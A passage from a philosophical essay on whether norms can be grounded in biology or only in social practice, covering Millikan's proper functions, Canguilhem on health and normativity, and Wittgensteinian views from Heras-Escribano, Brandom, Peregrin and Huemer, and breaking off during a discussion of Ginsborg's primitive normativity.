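She answers that the exception contributes nothing to the explanation of those successes. A coat keeps its owner warm because it is fur-lined, not because it is fur-lined and red. Likewise, males caught females because they turned as the hoverfly rule requires. She then supposes that all normal hoverflies have a blind spot for exactly these speeds, so that the quoverfly rule describes what they are disposed to do. It still isn't their rule, because sitting still at those speeds never helped an ancestor to mate. A male that sits still has failed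 to do what he is supposed to do, even though every other male would do the same, and a purely dispositional account can't give this result.

The argument assumes that the exception really is an addition to a simpler rule. Someone could invent concepts in which the quoverfly rule was the simple one and the hoverfly rule needed an extra clause. Millikan admits this, and says she relies on a distinction between natural and artificial properties, and between laws of nature and mere regularities. She is entitled to say that defending these distinctions is another project, but selection history then excludes the quoverfly rule only if we also assume a view about which properties are natural.

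Choosing between two descriptions of a function is harder when both seem natural. *Biofunctions* uses an example from the philosopher Elliott Sober, in which fruit flies live in great heat for many generations and evolve thicker skins. These skins would also protect them from cold, which none of their ancestors faced. Millikan agrees with Sober that the skin's function is insulation, not just protection from heat, because it works by blocking the flow of heat in both directions. She holds that a function should have the most general description that explains how the trait works. On this view, the balance organs in an astronaut's ears still perform their function on the moon.

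This principle settles many cases, but it may not always pick out a single description. Millikan accepts some vagueness in functions because she thinks divisions in nature are seldom sharp. This vagueness is harmless for the skin of a fruit fly but would be a serious problem for addition, where 68 + 57 has exactly one correct answer.

### Rules that no ancestor followed

Millikan has to explain how people can acquire biological purposes by learning, since evolution has not given anyone an instinct for long addition. She starts with mechanisms whose function is to produce a relation. A chameleon's colour mechanism may turn it brown one day and green another, but its function is always to match the skin to the background. Against a brown background, it is supposed to turn the skin brown. An adding machine likewise produces different numbers, but always the sum. A mechanism can therefore have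 a definite task in a situation that none of its ancestors encountered.

According to Millikan, animals can acquire biological purposes through learning. A rat that falls ill within a few hours of eating something later avoids anything with the same taste. If it eats soap and then falls ill, it acquires the biological purpose of not eating what tastes like soap, even if no rat has ever eaten soap before. This is so even if the soap was harmless and an infection caused the illness. Fulfilling a biological purpose is not always good for the animal, since a rat could learn in this way to avoid corn when corn was the only food that would save it from starving. Some biological purposes are also ones that most people would call unnatural. A circus poodle riding a bicycle, for example, is using general learning abilities that helped its ancestors get food.

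Millikan calls functions like the rat's new one "derived". They follow from an inherited function together with the animal's circumstances, and nobody sets them, unlike the derived norm of a blood pump.

Millikan explains human rule-following in the same way. Humans inherit a finite number of mechanisms for forming concepts, and these mechanisms have biological purposes. When a child learns arithmetic, the mechanisms and the training together determine what she means by "plus", including for sums she will never do. Other people with similar brains and training mean the same thing. Millikan leaves it to psychologists to discover what the mechanisms are.

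The sceptic can now ask whether the child's way of learning leads from her classroom examples to plus or to quus. Millikan could repeat her answer about the quoverfly, that a learning rule with an odd exception would not explain any better why this way of learning helped our ancestors. She could state the hoverfly's rule and say why it worked, but for human concepts she offers only an outline. The missing details matter because, as she notes in *Biofunctions*, if a machine looks up each answer in a stored table, no general relation explains how it gets its sums right. Whether a child has learned a rule for all numbers could likewise depend on how she does her sums.

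In *Grounding Normativity in Biology*, Pelland (2019) tries to fill in part of the outline with research on the number sense. Psychologists have found evidence of two innate systems in infants and other animals. The approximate number system estimates how many things are present, with less precision for larger numbers. The object-file system keeps track of up to four objects. Pelland argues that adding builds on counting, which builds on links between number words and quantities that such systems already represent. A sceptic who keeps asking what makes this counting and not "quounting" eventually reaches a system whose rules evolved, and Millikan's answer applies to those rules.

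The approximate system can't reliably distinguish 125 things from 124, and the object-file system handles no more than four, so exact arithmetic needs some further step. Pelland acknowledges that psychologists have not agreed on what that step is. A child would have to acquire plus instead of quus at this step.

### Customs and conventions

Proper functions do not require genes. People copy words and customs from one another, and some of these words and customs last because of what they do. A mispronounced word still has the function of the word that the speaker was copying, even if nobody understands it.

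Millikan, in *Language Conventions Made Simple*, describes conventions as patterns that people reproduce and that spread partly through the weight of precedent, rather than, for example, because they work better than any alternative. Some conventions coordinate people. Drivers in a country keep to the right because others do, though keeping to the left would work equally well. The rule about waiting for the host could be a convention like this. If guests copy it from one another, and it has lasted because it lets everyone start the meal together, then starting together is its function, and a guest who eats early prevents the custom from doing what it is supposed to do.

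It does not follow that the guest ought to have waited. A review of legal uses of the theory in the online journal Jotwell points out that Millikan's conventions do not prescribe future conduct. A convention can exist without general compliance, and the people who take part need not expect anything of one another or know what the convention is for. Selection among customs can explain why the guests wait and what their waiting achieves, but something else must explain why they are entitled to complain when one of them doesn't wait.

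### Whether biological norms are real norms

The philosopher Martin Kusch, whom Pelland quotes, objects that talk of biological norms is only metaphorical. A literal norm has an authority that introduces it and punishes deviation, and evolution has no such authority. Worse, he argues, we must understand literal norms before we can understand the metaphor, and literal norms involve intentions, which Millikan was trying to explain.

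Pelland replies that Kusch assumes what he needs to prove. If every norm needs an authority, the authority's decisions about what to punish must also be governed by a norm, and that norm would need another authority. Replacing the authority with social agreement doesn't help, because a sceptic can ask what makes people's behaviour agreement rather than "quagreement". Pelland adds that many norms of language have no author. Abbreviations such as "LOL" spread because they suited small screens and keyboards, without anyone declaring them correct.

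The regress is a real problem for Kusch. The example of "LOL" is weaker, because a norm can lack an author and still depend on people who correct its misuse. Pelland also points to dyscalculia, which prevents some people from learning what "+" means however much others teach them. This shows that understanding arithmetic requires a certain kind of brain, but not that the brain's functions make 125 the correct answer.

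Hutto and Satne (2015), in *The natural origins of content*, object to a different step, the assumption that a creature whose activity is directed at something must always represent it. The Brains Blog's *Evolving Enactivism* defends the similar view that we can fully explain such activity without mentioning representations. If this is right, selection can make catching females the hoverfly's target without giving him any thought that could be true or false. Millikan can accept that for the hoverfly, since his purpose is unexpressed. But she also wants to explain what people mean by their words, which requires standards of truth as well as success.

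Pelland allows that there may be several kinds of rule, and suggests that they all involve an expectation about how the world is supposed to behave. Infants look longer at events that seem impossible, and an adult who hears that 57 + 68 makes 5 feels that something is wrong. However, a failed expectation is often just a failed prediction, as when a comet arrives later than expected.

Whether biological norms are real norms depends on what a real norm must do. Kripke's problem about error requires only a standard that someone's dispositions can fail to meet, and proper functions provide one. If a real norm must also give people reasons, proper functions don't qualify. Millikan calls them non-evaluative, so she doesn't need to claim that they are real norms in this sense.

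### A heart without a history

Suppose that scattered molecules come together by chance and form an exact double of a living person. Its heart beats and its eyes follow moving objects. On Millikan's account, none of its organs has a proper function, because the double is not a copy of anything in the required sense and nothing with a proper function produced it. It therefore falls under no norms. If someone asked it for 68 + 57, it would say "125", but the answer would be neither right nor wrong.

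Millikan knows that many people find this absurd. She compares the double's heart to fool's gold, which looks like gold without being gold. In the actual world, nothing nearly as complex as a person has ever existed without a history of selection, so complex organization is excellent evidence of functions. She argues that it is still only evidence, just as red litmus paper is evidence of acid but does not make something an acid. An imaginary exception does not refute her theory, just as an imaginary liquid that looked like water would not refute chemistry.

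She also argues that accounts based on the present implicitly depend on history. A mouse is disposed to run from a cat, but not under water or without oxygen, so to describe its dispositions we have to say which conditions are normal. These can't be the average conditions. If someone threw all mice but one into outer space, the average conditions for mice would be those of outer space, but the mouse left on earth would be no different. Normal conditions must be something like those in which mice have historically survived. This is a good argument against some accounts of function, but it does not remove the oddity of the double. If the double's heart stopped, the double would die, and a cardiologist would have the same work to do as with any other patient.

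On a self-maintenance account, the double has functions from its first moment, because its parts already keep one another going. Both accounts imply that a sterile mule's heart is supposed to pump. Burelli (2019), in *Norms from Nature*, uses the mule to illustrate Millikan's view that a heart's function depends on past reproduction. On Millikan's view, the mule's heart is supposed to pump because its ancestors' hearts did, even though it will never help the mule reproduce. On the self-maintenance account, it is supposed to pump because the mule would otherwise die.

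The accounts disagree when an organism's surroundings change. Grey squirrels flee in zigzags, which works well against heavy predators but badly against cars. On Millikan's account, a squirrel that zigzags in front of a car is doing what selection favoured, though it no longer helps. On Barandiaran's account, the behaviour malfunctions because it takes the squirrel closer to death. Burelli describes the opposite case, a polar bear with a mutation that makes it sweat heavily. The mutation would kill the bear in the Arctic, but someone moves it to the equator, where sweating keeps it alive. On the selection account, the sweat glands have no function yet, and will acquire one only if the bear has descendants and sweating causes the trait to spread among them. On Barandiaran's account, the glands can have a function as soon as the rest of the bear's body depends on them.

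## Canguilhem on living things that set new norms

The accounts based on survival and on ancestry both apply an existing standard to the polar bear at the equator. Georges Canguilhem, a philosophy teacher who trained as a physician, thought that living things can also change the standards they live by. He argued this in his 1943 medical thesis, which he enlarged in 1966 and which is known in English as *The Normal and the Pathological*.

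Canguilhem's main target was the view that disease differs from health only in quantity, which he traced to nineteenth-century physiology and especially to Claude Bernard. On this view, a diabetic simply has more sugar in the blood than other people. In a shorter essay also called *The Normal and the Pathological*, Canguilhem replies that this may be true of a single measurement but not of the whole organism. Diabetes changes how the body uses food, so a diabetic lives differently from before, with new limits on what she can safely do.

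For Canguilhem, a sick person's body still has norms and works in an organized way, but its norms allow her to do less. A healthy person is "capable of several norms". She can miss a meal, catch a cold or move to a colder country, and her body will find a new balance each time. Canguilhem calls health the luxury of being able to fall ill and recover. He writes in the book that a healthy person is "normative" as well as normal, meaning that she can establish new norms in new situations. Paul Rabinow quotes this passage in his introduction to *A Vital Rationalist* (1994), a selection of Canguilhem's writings.

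Canguilhem relied heavily on Kurt Goldstein, a neurologist who treated German soldiers with brain injuries from the First World War. Many of these patients managed well as long as nothing in their day changed. They kept their belongings in strict order and avoided unfamiliar tasks. When they faced a task they could not do, they became anxious and confused, and for a while they failed at things they could usually do. Goldstein called this a catastrophic reaction and said such patients lived in a "shrunken" environment.

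On Canguilhem's account, each of these men is still ill, though he might seem to have recovered to a visitor who saw him only in his tidy room. He is ill because he can live by only one norm, which works only in that room. He is in no danger on the ward, so measuring how close he is to death would miss most of what is wrong with him.

The same idea helps with the kidney donor, a difficult case for Barandiaran. Her remaining kidney meets all her present needs, but she has less in reserve if it becomes diseased. Canguilhem can count this as a loss, though few people would call a healthy donor ill.

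### Why the average is the wrong measure

Canguilhem thought that medicine constantly confuses two meanings of "normal", "typical" and "as it should be". An endurance athlete with a resting heart rate of 40 beats a minute, far below the average, may be in excellent health, while the same rate might make someone else faint. In the book's chapter on disease, cure and health (*Doença, Cura, Saúde* in the Portuguese edition), he agrees with Goldstein that an average cannot show whether a particular patient is normal. That depends on whether she can cope with the demands of her own surroundings.

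Canguilhem also argues from evolution. A useful new trait is rare when it first appears, so if rare traits were pathological, we would have to conclude that the pathological can produce the normal by reproducing.

In *The Normativity of Group Agents*, Lewis-Martin retells one of the book's examples, a species of moth in which black individuals replaced grey ones in industrial parts of England and Germany. The black moths were more vigorous, but in ordinary woodland they stood out against the bark and birds ate them. They did better in industrial areas because there were fewer birds. Canguilhem concluded that only the relation between an organism and its environment can be normal, not either one by itself. Biologists now put more weight on the soot that darkened the trees and hid the black moths, but his conclusion does not depend on which explanation is right.

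Canguilhem holds that there is a real boundary between health and disease, although it lies in different places for different people. For any one person, the change from health to illness is real, and she usually notices it.

Some critics think this makes disease too subjective. According to *Georges Canguilhem on Sex Determination*, they include Christopher Boorse, a philosopher of medicine who defines health by the functioning typical of a species. A person with a slow-growing tumour may feel well, and it would be odd to say that her illness begins only when she notices it. Canguilhem has a good answer if he judges illness by what she can do rather than how she feels, because people can lose the capacity to cope with future demands without knowing it. But he does not always do this. When he considers the objection that calling disease "inferior" is subjective, he accepts this and replies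 only that the subjectivity is universal, since people everywhere have practised medicine.

The appeal to capacities runs into difficulty with congenital conditions. Canguilhem says that disease excludes a person from a way of life that she used to have and that other people still have. Someone born with a weak heart never had that way of life, so she can only be compared with other people. The comparison need not be with the average, but the standard no longer comes from the individual alone.

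### Machines and disease

The anatomist Xavier Bichat remarked in 1801 that there is no pathological astronomy, because planets never depart from their natural behaviour and so never need a cure. In *Machine and Organism*, a lecture translated into English in 1992, Canguilhem applies the remark to machines. A clock that loses ten minutes a day follows the laws of mechanics as exactly as an accurate one, and is faulty only relative to people's purposes. A severely malformed animal is still a living thing with its own way of surviving, but Canguilhem says there are no monstrous machines.

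Canguilhem gives two kinds of reason for the difference. The first is that an organism builds, maintains, regulates and repairs itself, but a machine needs an engineer to build it and a mechanic to look after it. He knew that some machines regulate themselves, but he described these as machines that people have attached to other machines, and thought that this only moved the dependence on people one step back.

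His other reason is that organisms are less tied to fixed purposes than machines are, which reverses the usual view that organisms have purposes and machines are mere mechanism. Each part of a machine has a definite job, and only a part of the same type can replace it, while organs can often do one another's work. Young children with damage to one side of the brain seldom lose the ability to speak permanently, because other areas take over.

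Canguilhem also describes an experiment by the biologist Robert Courrier, who took a placenta from the uterus of a pregnant rabbit and placed it in her abdominal cavity, where it attached to the intestine. Courrier also removed her ovaries. The placentas still in the uterus aborted, but the one on the intestine developed to term. The intestine had functioned as a uterus, although no designer had assigned it that role.

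Hans Driesch's work on sea urchins supports the same conclusion. When he separated the first two cells of an embryo, each grew into a complete larva. If the embryo had been a mechanism with a fixed place for every part, each cell should have produced half a larva or nothing.

These cases show how flexible organisms are, but flexibility is a matter of degree, and engineers have since built machines that alter their own settings. The argument about origins is stronger, because a machine that works around a broken part may still do so only to perform a task its designer chose. Canguilhem says that biological organization seems to be the basis of a machine's purpose "as long as a machine cannot construct itself", so he does not claim to have proved this of every possible machine.

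Soto and Sonnenschein (2023), biologists who follow Canguilhem, treat the tendency to make mistakes as unique to biological systems in *Georges Canguilhem, the Health-Disease Transition*. This is plausible only if we exclude mistakes judged against a derived norm, such as those of a faulty calculator.

### Why a society is not an organism

If living things set their own norms, and people are living things, social norms might seem to be biological norms on a larger scale. The physiologist Walter Cannon came close to this idea in the epilogue to *The Wisdom of the Body*. He had coined the word "homeostasis" for the way the body keeps its internal conditions steady, and he thought nations had something similar. In his view, conservative governments provoke reformers and strict reformers provoke a wish for freedom, so a country rarely goes to a disastrous extreme in either direction.

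Canguilhem criticized the comparison between political swings from party to party and the body's regulation of itself in *The Problem of Regulation in the Organism and in Society*, a 1955 lecture. He answered that such swings happen only under parliamentary government, which is a historical invention for channelling discontent. A mammal does not have to invent a way of keeping warm, because it has one by being a mammal.

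Canguilhem observes that doctors may argue over what is wrong with a patient's liver and how to treat it, but they all want the liver to secrete bile again. In politics, he says, people of goodwill readily agree that child labour or arbitrary policing is an evil, but they disagree over reforms because they have different ideas of a good society. He explains this difference by saying that an organism has its norm just by existing, while a society has no purpose of its own. A society is more like a tool, and people have to add its regulation from outside and maintain it.

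In the essays he added to the book in 1966, he made the same point about rules. An organism's rules are immanent in it, meaning its parts work together without anything having to state how. A society's rules have to be represented, learned and applied. A child's kidneys filter blood without instruction, but somebody has to teach her to wait for the host. She can also misunderstand the rule, as the pupil misunderstood "+2", an error her kidneys cannot make even though they can fail.

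Canguilhem still thought that biological and social norms affect each other. Domestic animals survive with abnormalities that would kill them in the wild, and human societies compensate for many more. Poor eyesight is a serious handicap for a hunter but a minor one for an office worker with glasses. Whether a condition counts as a disease in humans therefore depends partly on how people have arranged their lives. This is the reverse of the claim that social norms rest on biological ones.

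The observation about disagreement is weaker than Canguilhem suggests, because people do argue about the norms of the body. Many deaf people, for example, reject the idea that deafness is a defect that medicine should correct. In the lecture, Canguilhem says that the ideal for a sick organism is a healthy organism of the same species. This does not fit well with the book, where he says that the individual must always be the point of reference. If bodies can be healthy in many ways, it is less obvious what a cure should restore.

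Some who build on Canguilhem's work also reject his conclusion about society. Lewis-Martin traces the organizational account of norms back to him and applies it to firms, parties and charities. The members of a firm come and go while its structure remains, and the firm has to earn money to survive. On this view, a firm's most basic norms come from the conditions of its survival, and it can adopt others if it still earns enough to survive. For example, a fast-food chain may close on Sundays because of its founder's religion.

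Lewis-Martin's account explains why firms sometimes act against the interests of the people who work in them, which would be surprising if a firm were only their tool. But the owners of a firm can close it once it has done what they wanted, without anything having gone wrong. The death of a healthy animal is different, and Canguilhem's distinction helps to explain why.

### Whether setting a norm is more than adjusting

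Canguilhem's position depends on the idea that organisms set norms and do not merely adjust to their surroundings. A useful test is how the kidneys respond to high altitude, where the blood carries less oxygen. They release more of a hormone that makes the bone marrow produce red blood cells. After some weeks, a person may have a red cell count that would worry a doctor at sea level but is normal in the mountains.

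In Canguilhem's terms, her body has established a new physiological order. But her kidneys still respond to a lack of oxygen as they did before. Her red cell count has changed, while the standard of error, a sufficient supply of oxygen, is the same. An air-conditioning system with separate summer and winter settings also changes its target with the season, and nobody thinks it has set itself a norm.

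A patient can do more than adjust to an illness. Suppose a woman with heart failure can no longer climb the stairs. If she moves her bed to the ground floor and carries on as before, she has adjusted. But she may also come to think she used to care too much about keeping a perfect house, and begin to judge her days by something else. She has then revised a rule, because she found her old standard inadequate and replaced it.

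Canguilhem seems to mean something like this when he writes about the mind. He describes freedom as a power to revise norms and set new ones, and says a mentally ill person may be abnormal because he obeys his norms too well. He presents this power as parallel to what a healthy body does. The parallel is suggestive, but he does not show that a kidney and a patient have the same power in different degrees, and the examples suggest that they do not.

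Even if organisms do set their own norms, some norms must be worse than others for anything to count as a disease. If whatever norm an organism adopted were the right one for it, a sick person's norms would be as good as a healthy person's. Canguilhem therefore ranks norms, and those of the brain-injured patient are worse because they work in fewer situations. But neither the patient nor any other organism set the standard that makes a wider range better than a narrower one. Canguilhem would say that life is never indifferent to its own conditions. This may be true, but it leaves the "should" as unexplained as it was for the simulated cell.

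Later writers have complained that Canguilhem does not explain how organisms come to have norms. Barandiaran and Egbert credit him with the distinction between establishing a norm and following one, and quote his claim that life is "a normative activity", but they turn to Jonas for an account of how this happens. Lewis-Martin makes the criticism explicit, saying that Canguilhem locates the origin of norms between an organism and its environment without saying what the organism contributes. The criticism is fair, because Canguilhem describes what people can do when they have the capacity to set norms, and what they lose when they lose that capacity, but not what in the body provides it.

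Canguilhem wrote that living, even for an animal, means facing risks and overcoming them, not just preserving oneself. Barandiaran and Egbert later proposed a mechanism, but it addresses a narrower question because their simulated cell never acquires a new norm.

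## The view that all norms are social

Canguilhem distinguished social rules from biological norms because people have to learn social rules, whereas a kidney filters blood without instruction. Many philosophers influenced by Wittgenstein deny that the kidney has any norm apart from the standards of the people who judge it.

### The argument from correction

Wittgenstein wrote that nobody can obey a rule "privately", because thinking that one was obeying it would then be the same thing as obeying it. The argument that philosophers have built on this remark has four premises:

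1. A norm requires a difference between acting correctly and seeming to oneself to act correctly.
2. Anyone who follows a norm must be able to tell these apart.
3. Someone who has always been alone cannot tell them apart, because she can check how one thing seems to her only against how other things seem to her.
4. Other people can teach her the difference by correcting her.

If the premises are true, nobody can follow a norm without having belonged to a community.

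Wittgenstein imagined a man who writes "S" in a diary whenever he has a certain sensation. A month later he writes "S" again and wonders whether the sensation is really the same. He can only consult his memory of the first occasion, and he has nothing to check that memory against. Wittgenstein compared this to buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure that its report was true. By contrast, when a small child calls a lemon an orange, an adult corrects her, and she learns that she can be sure of a word and still be using it wrongly.

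Nearly everyone accepts that a norm requires the possibility of error, but it is less obvious that whoever is subject to the norm must be able to recognize the error. Millikan's hoverfly makes an error when it turns in the wrong direction, though it will never know this. Defenders of the argument can answer that the fly only conforms or fails to conform to a rule, and that following a rule requires more than that. This is a good answer, but it limits the conclusion to following norms and leaves open whether some norms apply to creatures that can't follow them.

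The diary example also makes the premise about solitary agents seem less doubtful than it is, because a sensation leaves nothing behind to check. A woman who builds a shelter alone can see it fall down and know that she was wrong about something. A defender of the premise has to say that she has learned only that the shelter failed, not that she did anything incorrect.

### A bacterium that nobody can correct

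Heras-Escribano, Noble and de Pinedo, in *The only wrong cell is the dead one* (2013), use the argument against enactivism, including Barandiaran and Egbert's claim that a single cell can both set a norm and follow it. They argue that enactivists confuse norms with dispositions. A thing can have a disposition without ever showing it. For example, a sugar cube wrapped in plastic is still soluble, even though it doesn't dissolve when placed in a glass of water. An animal can also acquire dispositions. A dog that used to growl when its master picked up its bowl may now sit down instead.

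Heras-Escribano and colleagues' main example is Manolo, a heavy smoker who lights a cigarette every time he sees one. His doctor tells him that he is very likely to develop a chronic respiratory disease if he continues. Manolo is still disposed to smoke, but he now stops himself. They attribute this to a norm, which comes from outside him and can hold back a disposition in circumstances that would otherwise trigger it. After enough corrections, the norm may eliminate the disposition.

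They find nothing like this in a bacterium. Nobody can correct it for behaving one way rather than another. It also seems to have no dispositions for a norm to restrain, since all its dispositions help it survive or helped its ancestors survive. They therefore propose to describe its movement towards sugar as a disposition. They are willing to call the movement goal-directed and accept that it can succeed or fail, but they deny that it can be incorrect. In their summary, following a norm requires a community, the possibility of error, criteria for correcting errors, an ability to distinguish following the norm from thinking that one is following it, and sanctions through which people learn the criteria.

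Manolo is a poor example for Heras-Escribano and colleagues. He stops because he might get a lung disease, which a defender of the self-maintenance account would call bad for him whatever anyone thinks. The doctor gave him information, and he might have reached the same conclusion alone by listening to his cough. They could reply that he can hold himself back for a reason only because other people once taught him to, but the example does not show this. One disposition can also hold back another without a norm. *E. coli* can live on lactose, but it makes very little of the enzyme it needs to digest lactose while it has enough glucose.

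They also claim that nobody can distinguish a failure due to the cell's behaviour from one due to a hostile environment. But we can tell them apart in Barandiaran and Egbert's model. The simulated cell that died was heading for the food, so its death was due to its environment. A cell that swam away from food within its reach would have died because of its behaviour. Such a cell is going wrong before it dies, if "wrong" means heading for death. But it is not wrong in the same way as the guest who eats early, because she could have known better and the cell could not.

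Their complaint about circularity is stronger. They quote enactivists who define an agent by its actions, actions by the norms they serve, and those norms by the need to keep the agent going. Mossio and colleagues avoid this circle by describing organizational closure in causal terms before they mention norms, but they must then show how closure produces a norm.

### Following a rule alone

Heras-Escribano, Noble and de Pinedo (2015) accept in *Enactivism, action and normativity* that people do follow rules alone. Someone can invent a solitaire card game, play it correctly twice and forget about it. Robinson Crusoe can name the trees on his island and use the names consistently. Mary, who is tired of spilling milk from a carton, tries holding it the other way round and stops spilling it. On their reading, Wittgenstein ruled out only rules that just one agent could ever follow or judge, so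 other people must be able to share a rule even if none of them does.

This gives the community a smaller role. It teaches its members that what seems correct sometimes isn't, and they can then correct themselves without the community watching every act. A two-year-old who repeats a swear word has not learned this yet, so Heras-Escribano and colleagues think it makes no sense to judge her by the norm against swearing.

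The concession weakens the original argument. Whether others could share a rule depends on the rule, not on the history of the person who follows it. A woman who had never met anyone could build shelters in a way that visitors would understand as soon as they saw it. To deny that she follows a rule, Heras-Escribano and colleagues need the further claim that people can learn that they may be mistaken only from others. Evidence could refute this claim about how minds develop. A person also seems able to learn that she may be mistaken by spilling milk, although Mary had learned from other people first.

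One of the three, de Pinedo García (2020), later called their criticism of enactivists "misplaced" in *Ecological Psychology and Enactivism*. He now thinks that an action can accord with a rule as long as another agent in a similar position could act similarly to advance towards its goals. A frog that catches no flies will die even in a forest where nobody can observe it. We judge its attempts as good or bad because the frog cares about catching flies, not the other way round.

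He does not hold that biologists discover norms as they discover proteins. A place may be good for frogs because of a protein found there, but someone who calls it good is evaluating it, not just reporting the protein. He thinks it is a mistake to look for facts that make such evaluations true, and a dangerous one, since people who found no such facts might feel entitled to treat animals as things.

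De Pinedo García's new condition for according with a rule is easy to meet. A simulated cell meets it because a second cell could swim as the first one did, but this shows only that the first cell conforms. The frog differs from the cell because it cares, and he refuses to explain caring by any facts about the frog. His retraction therefore removes an objection to biological norms but does not explain them.

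### Brandom on rules and regularities

The American philosopher Robert Brandom gave the most detailed account of norms as social in *Making It Explicit* (1994). He begins by rejecting two simpler accounts.

He calls one of them regulism, the view that every norm is an explicit rule, such as a law or an instruction, and that acting correctly means doing what the rule requires. The regress of interpretations defeats this account, so at some point people must be able to act correctly without consulting a rule.

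The other account, regularism, identifies a norm with a pattern in what people do. One problem is that a norm would cease to exist if people broke it often enough, because their behaviour would no longer follow the pattern. Another is that any finite stretch of behaviour fits many patterns. Suppose that guests at a house have waited for the host before eating at fifty dinners, and he has never been more than half an hour late. Their behaviour fits both "wait for the host" and "wait for the host, but never longer than an hour". If he is two hours late and a guest starts eating after an hour, she breaks the first pattern but keeps to the second, and the fifty dinners do not show which of them was the norm. The same problem applies to the text on which engineers train a language model, since it is also a finite record of behaviour.

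Brandom concludes that norms are implicit in what people do before anyone states them, but are more than regular behaviour. He starts from normative attitudes, which in the simplest cases people express by rewarding or punishing one another. In his example, members of a community may enter a certain hut only if they display a particular kind of leaf. The others might beat anyone who enters without one, or they might bar him from the weekly festival. An outsider could describe the beating without mentioning norms, but barring him changes what he is permitted to do, so in that case the community enforces one norm by applying another.

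Brandom thinks that language depends on changes of this kind. Someone who says that Tom is in Lisbon commits herself to his being in Portugal, and she gives her listeners the right to ask how she knows. They keep track of what she is committed to and what she is entitled to say, and she does the same for them. She decides whether to make the claim, but not what it commits her to. Speakers are therefore answerable to one another, without needing a separate authority to judge them.

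A sanction can be a mistake. Suppose a short-sighted host scolds a guest for eating early when the guest was only moving his fork. The guest did nothing wrong, so the norm cannot be to avoid whatever brings a scolding. It has to concern what deserves a scolding, which is again a question of what is correct. The other guests may point out the mistake, but they could be mistaken too. If Brandom described their reactions only as a pattern, the problem of the fifty dinners would return, because the scoldings so far would also fit more than one pattern.

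Brandom accepts that norms govern sanctions too, and that his account never reaches a level without norms. It explains how norms depend on one another but not how they arose from anything non-normative. *Making It Explicit* presents a theory of meaning, and *Brandom on the sources of normativity* describes it as treating the concept of a social norm as primitive. The same article calls the opening chapter, where Brandom introduces the concept, one of the most unsatisfactory parts of the book. Some of his defenders think the circularity is harmless, because anyone who theorizes about norms already takes part in correcting other people and cannot step outside that practice. Even if they are right, this does not explain how such practices began.

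### Peregrin's natural history of correction

Jaroslav Peregrin, a Czech philosopher who builds on Brandom's work, tries to fit normative attitudes into the natural world. In *Inferentialism* (2014) he bases rules on behaviour directed at other behaviour. The members of a group do something in a regular way, and they react when someone departs from it, for example by protesting or refusing to cooperate, which tends to make that person conform again. A biologist could describe these reactions and explain how they evolved without using the word "ought". But a member of the group who tells a guest "you ought to wait" is reacting to the guest, not describing the group's reactions, and so she helps to keep the rule in force.

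Peregrin's account makes it easier to see how creatures without rules could have come to have them, but it is hard to say what kind of reaction is enough. Huemer's *Rule-governed Practices in the Natural World* (2020) follows the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars in denying that honeybees follow rules when they dance, partly because they do not seem to correct one another's errors. But honeybee workers destroy eggs laid by other workers, which leaves nearly all reproduction to the queen. If reactions that bring others into line are enough, bees have a norm about laying eggs. If the reactions must also express the judgement that something is wrong, Peregrin still has to explain that judgement. He could reply that norms emerged gradually and that bees have only some of what is needed, but he would then have to say what the rest is.

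### When everyone is wrong

If being correct were the same as being treated as correct by the community, a community could never make a mistake. Huemer discusses a speaker of seventeenth-century English who includes whales in a list of fish. She used the word as her contemporaries did, and none of them would have corrected her, yet in a sense she was mistaken, because whales are mammals. She made no mistake if "fish" at that time covered anything that swam in the sea, but this objection does not work for every shared belief. The belief that the sun went round the earth was false even when everyone held it.

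This is a serious problem for the argument from correction. According to that argument, a solitary agent has no norms because whatever seems right to her would be right. If whatever seems right to a community is right, then the community has no norms for the same reason.

A defender of the social view can accept that the community is always right about some norms. If everyone in a household thinks that guests should wait for the host, there may be nothing further for them to be wrong about. Claims about the world need a different answer, and Brandom's is that only individuals have opinions, so the community has none of its own that could settle whether such a claim is true. Each individual distinguishes what other people believe from what is true, and can do this for everyone else at once, so agreement never guarantees truth. This explains how people can think that everybody is mistaken,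 but not what makes that thought true, since each person's idea of what is true is one more opinion.

Following the philosopher John Haugeland, Huemer distinguishes whether a move is proper within a practice from whether it is right about its object in the world. In Haugeland's example, birds that eat butterflies have evolved to avoid yellow ones, most of which are poisonous. A starving bird that turns away from a harmless yellow butterfly behaves as its inherited pattern requires, although it would have done better to eat. Unlike people, the bird cannot take this into account. Huemer thinks that real rule-following includes being able to break a rule deliberately when it does not suit the situation.

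If facts about the world can show that a whole community is wrong, it is unclear why they cannot show that someone who lives alone is wrong. The best answer is that facts do not settle which standard people should apply to them. Dissection shows that whales have lungs and produce milk, but this counts against calling them fish only because of how biologists have chosen to classify animals. But a solitary naturalist could also adopt a classification and later find that she had put an animal in the wrong group. To exclude her, defenders of the social view would have to show that she could not adopt a standard on her own, and the fact that other people can correct someone's mistakes does not show that.

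### The first convention

People who create a norm by agreement must already know what counts as agreeing and that they have to keep agreements. If these norms came from an earlier agreement, that agreement would have needed the same norms, and so on without end. The regress is even clearer for language. Huemer observes that people could have invented chess by writing down its rules, but not their first language, because they would have needed a language to write in.

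Hume had already described conventions that need no agreement, such as two men rowing a boat who pull their oars together without having promised each other anything. Philosophers who think that all norms are social generally argue, similarly, that the practice came first and the stated rules later. People played football before anyone wrote a rulebook for it. Peregrin and Huemer both recommend games like football as examples, because playing them takes bodily skill, and people who think only of chess tend to imagine that a rule begins as a text.

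Huemer explains the earliest practices by what he calls calibration, in which human beings continually adjust their behaviour to that of the people around them, mostly without noticing. He considers this part of their biological nature. In grammar, for example, native speakers conform to many rules that they cannot state, while foreign learners can often state a rule and still get it wrong. Any competent speaker can point out an error, and no official authority is needed. An error that one person makes regularly is a quirk, but it can become the rule if enough people copy it.

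Calibration stops the regress, since nobody needs a norm to start copying others. But copying is only a regularity. Starlings in a flock continually adjust their flight to their neighbours, but it does not follow that a starling that turns late has broken a rule. At some point people began to treat departures from what others did as wrong, and Huemer does not think that the natural sciences can fully explain this. He argues that nobody can establish from outside whether a person is following a rule or merely behaving regularly, and that to understand rules one must take the point of view of a "we" who share them. This describes well how a newcomer joins a practice, but not how the first practice began, because there was not yet a "we" with rules to share.

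### Ginsborg's primitive normativity

The regress would be easier to stop if some steps could be appropriate before anyone had a rule, as Ginsborg suggests about Wittgenstein's pupil. In *Primitive Normativity and Skepticism about Rules* (2011), she develops this idea with the example of a girl who has learned to count by twos by copying other people, as children learn to count by ones. Nobody has told her to add 2, and she may not understand the question "What is 40 plus 2?" She counts to 40 and goes on to 42. When someone asks whether she should have said 43, she is puzzled and insists that 42 comes next.

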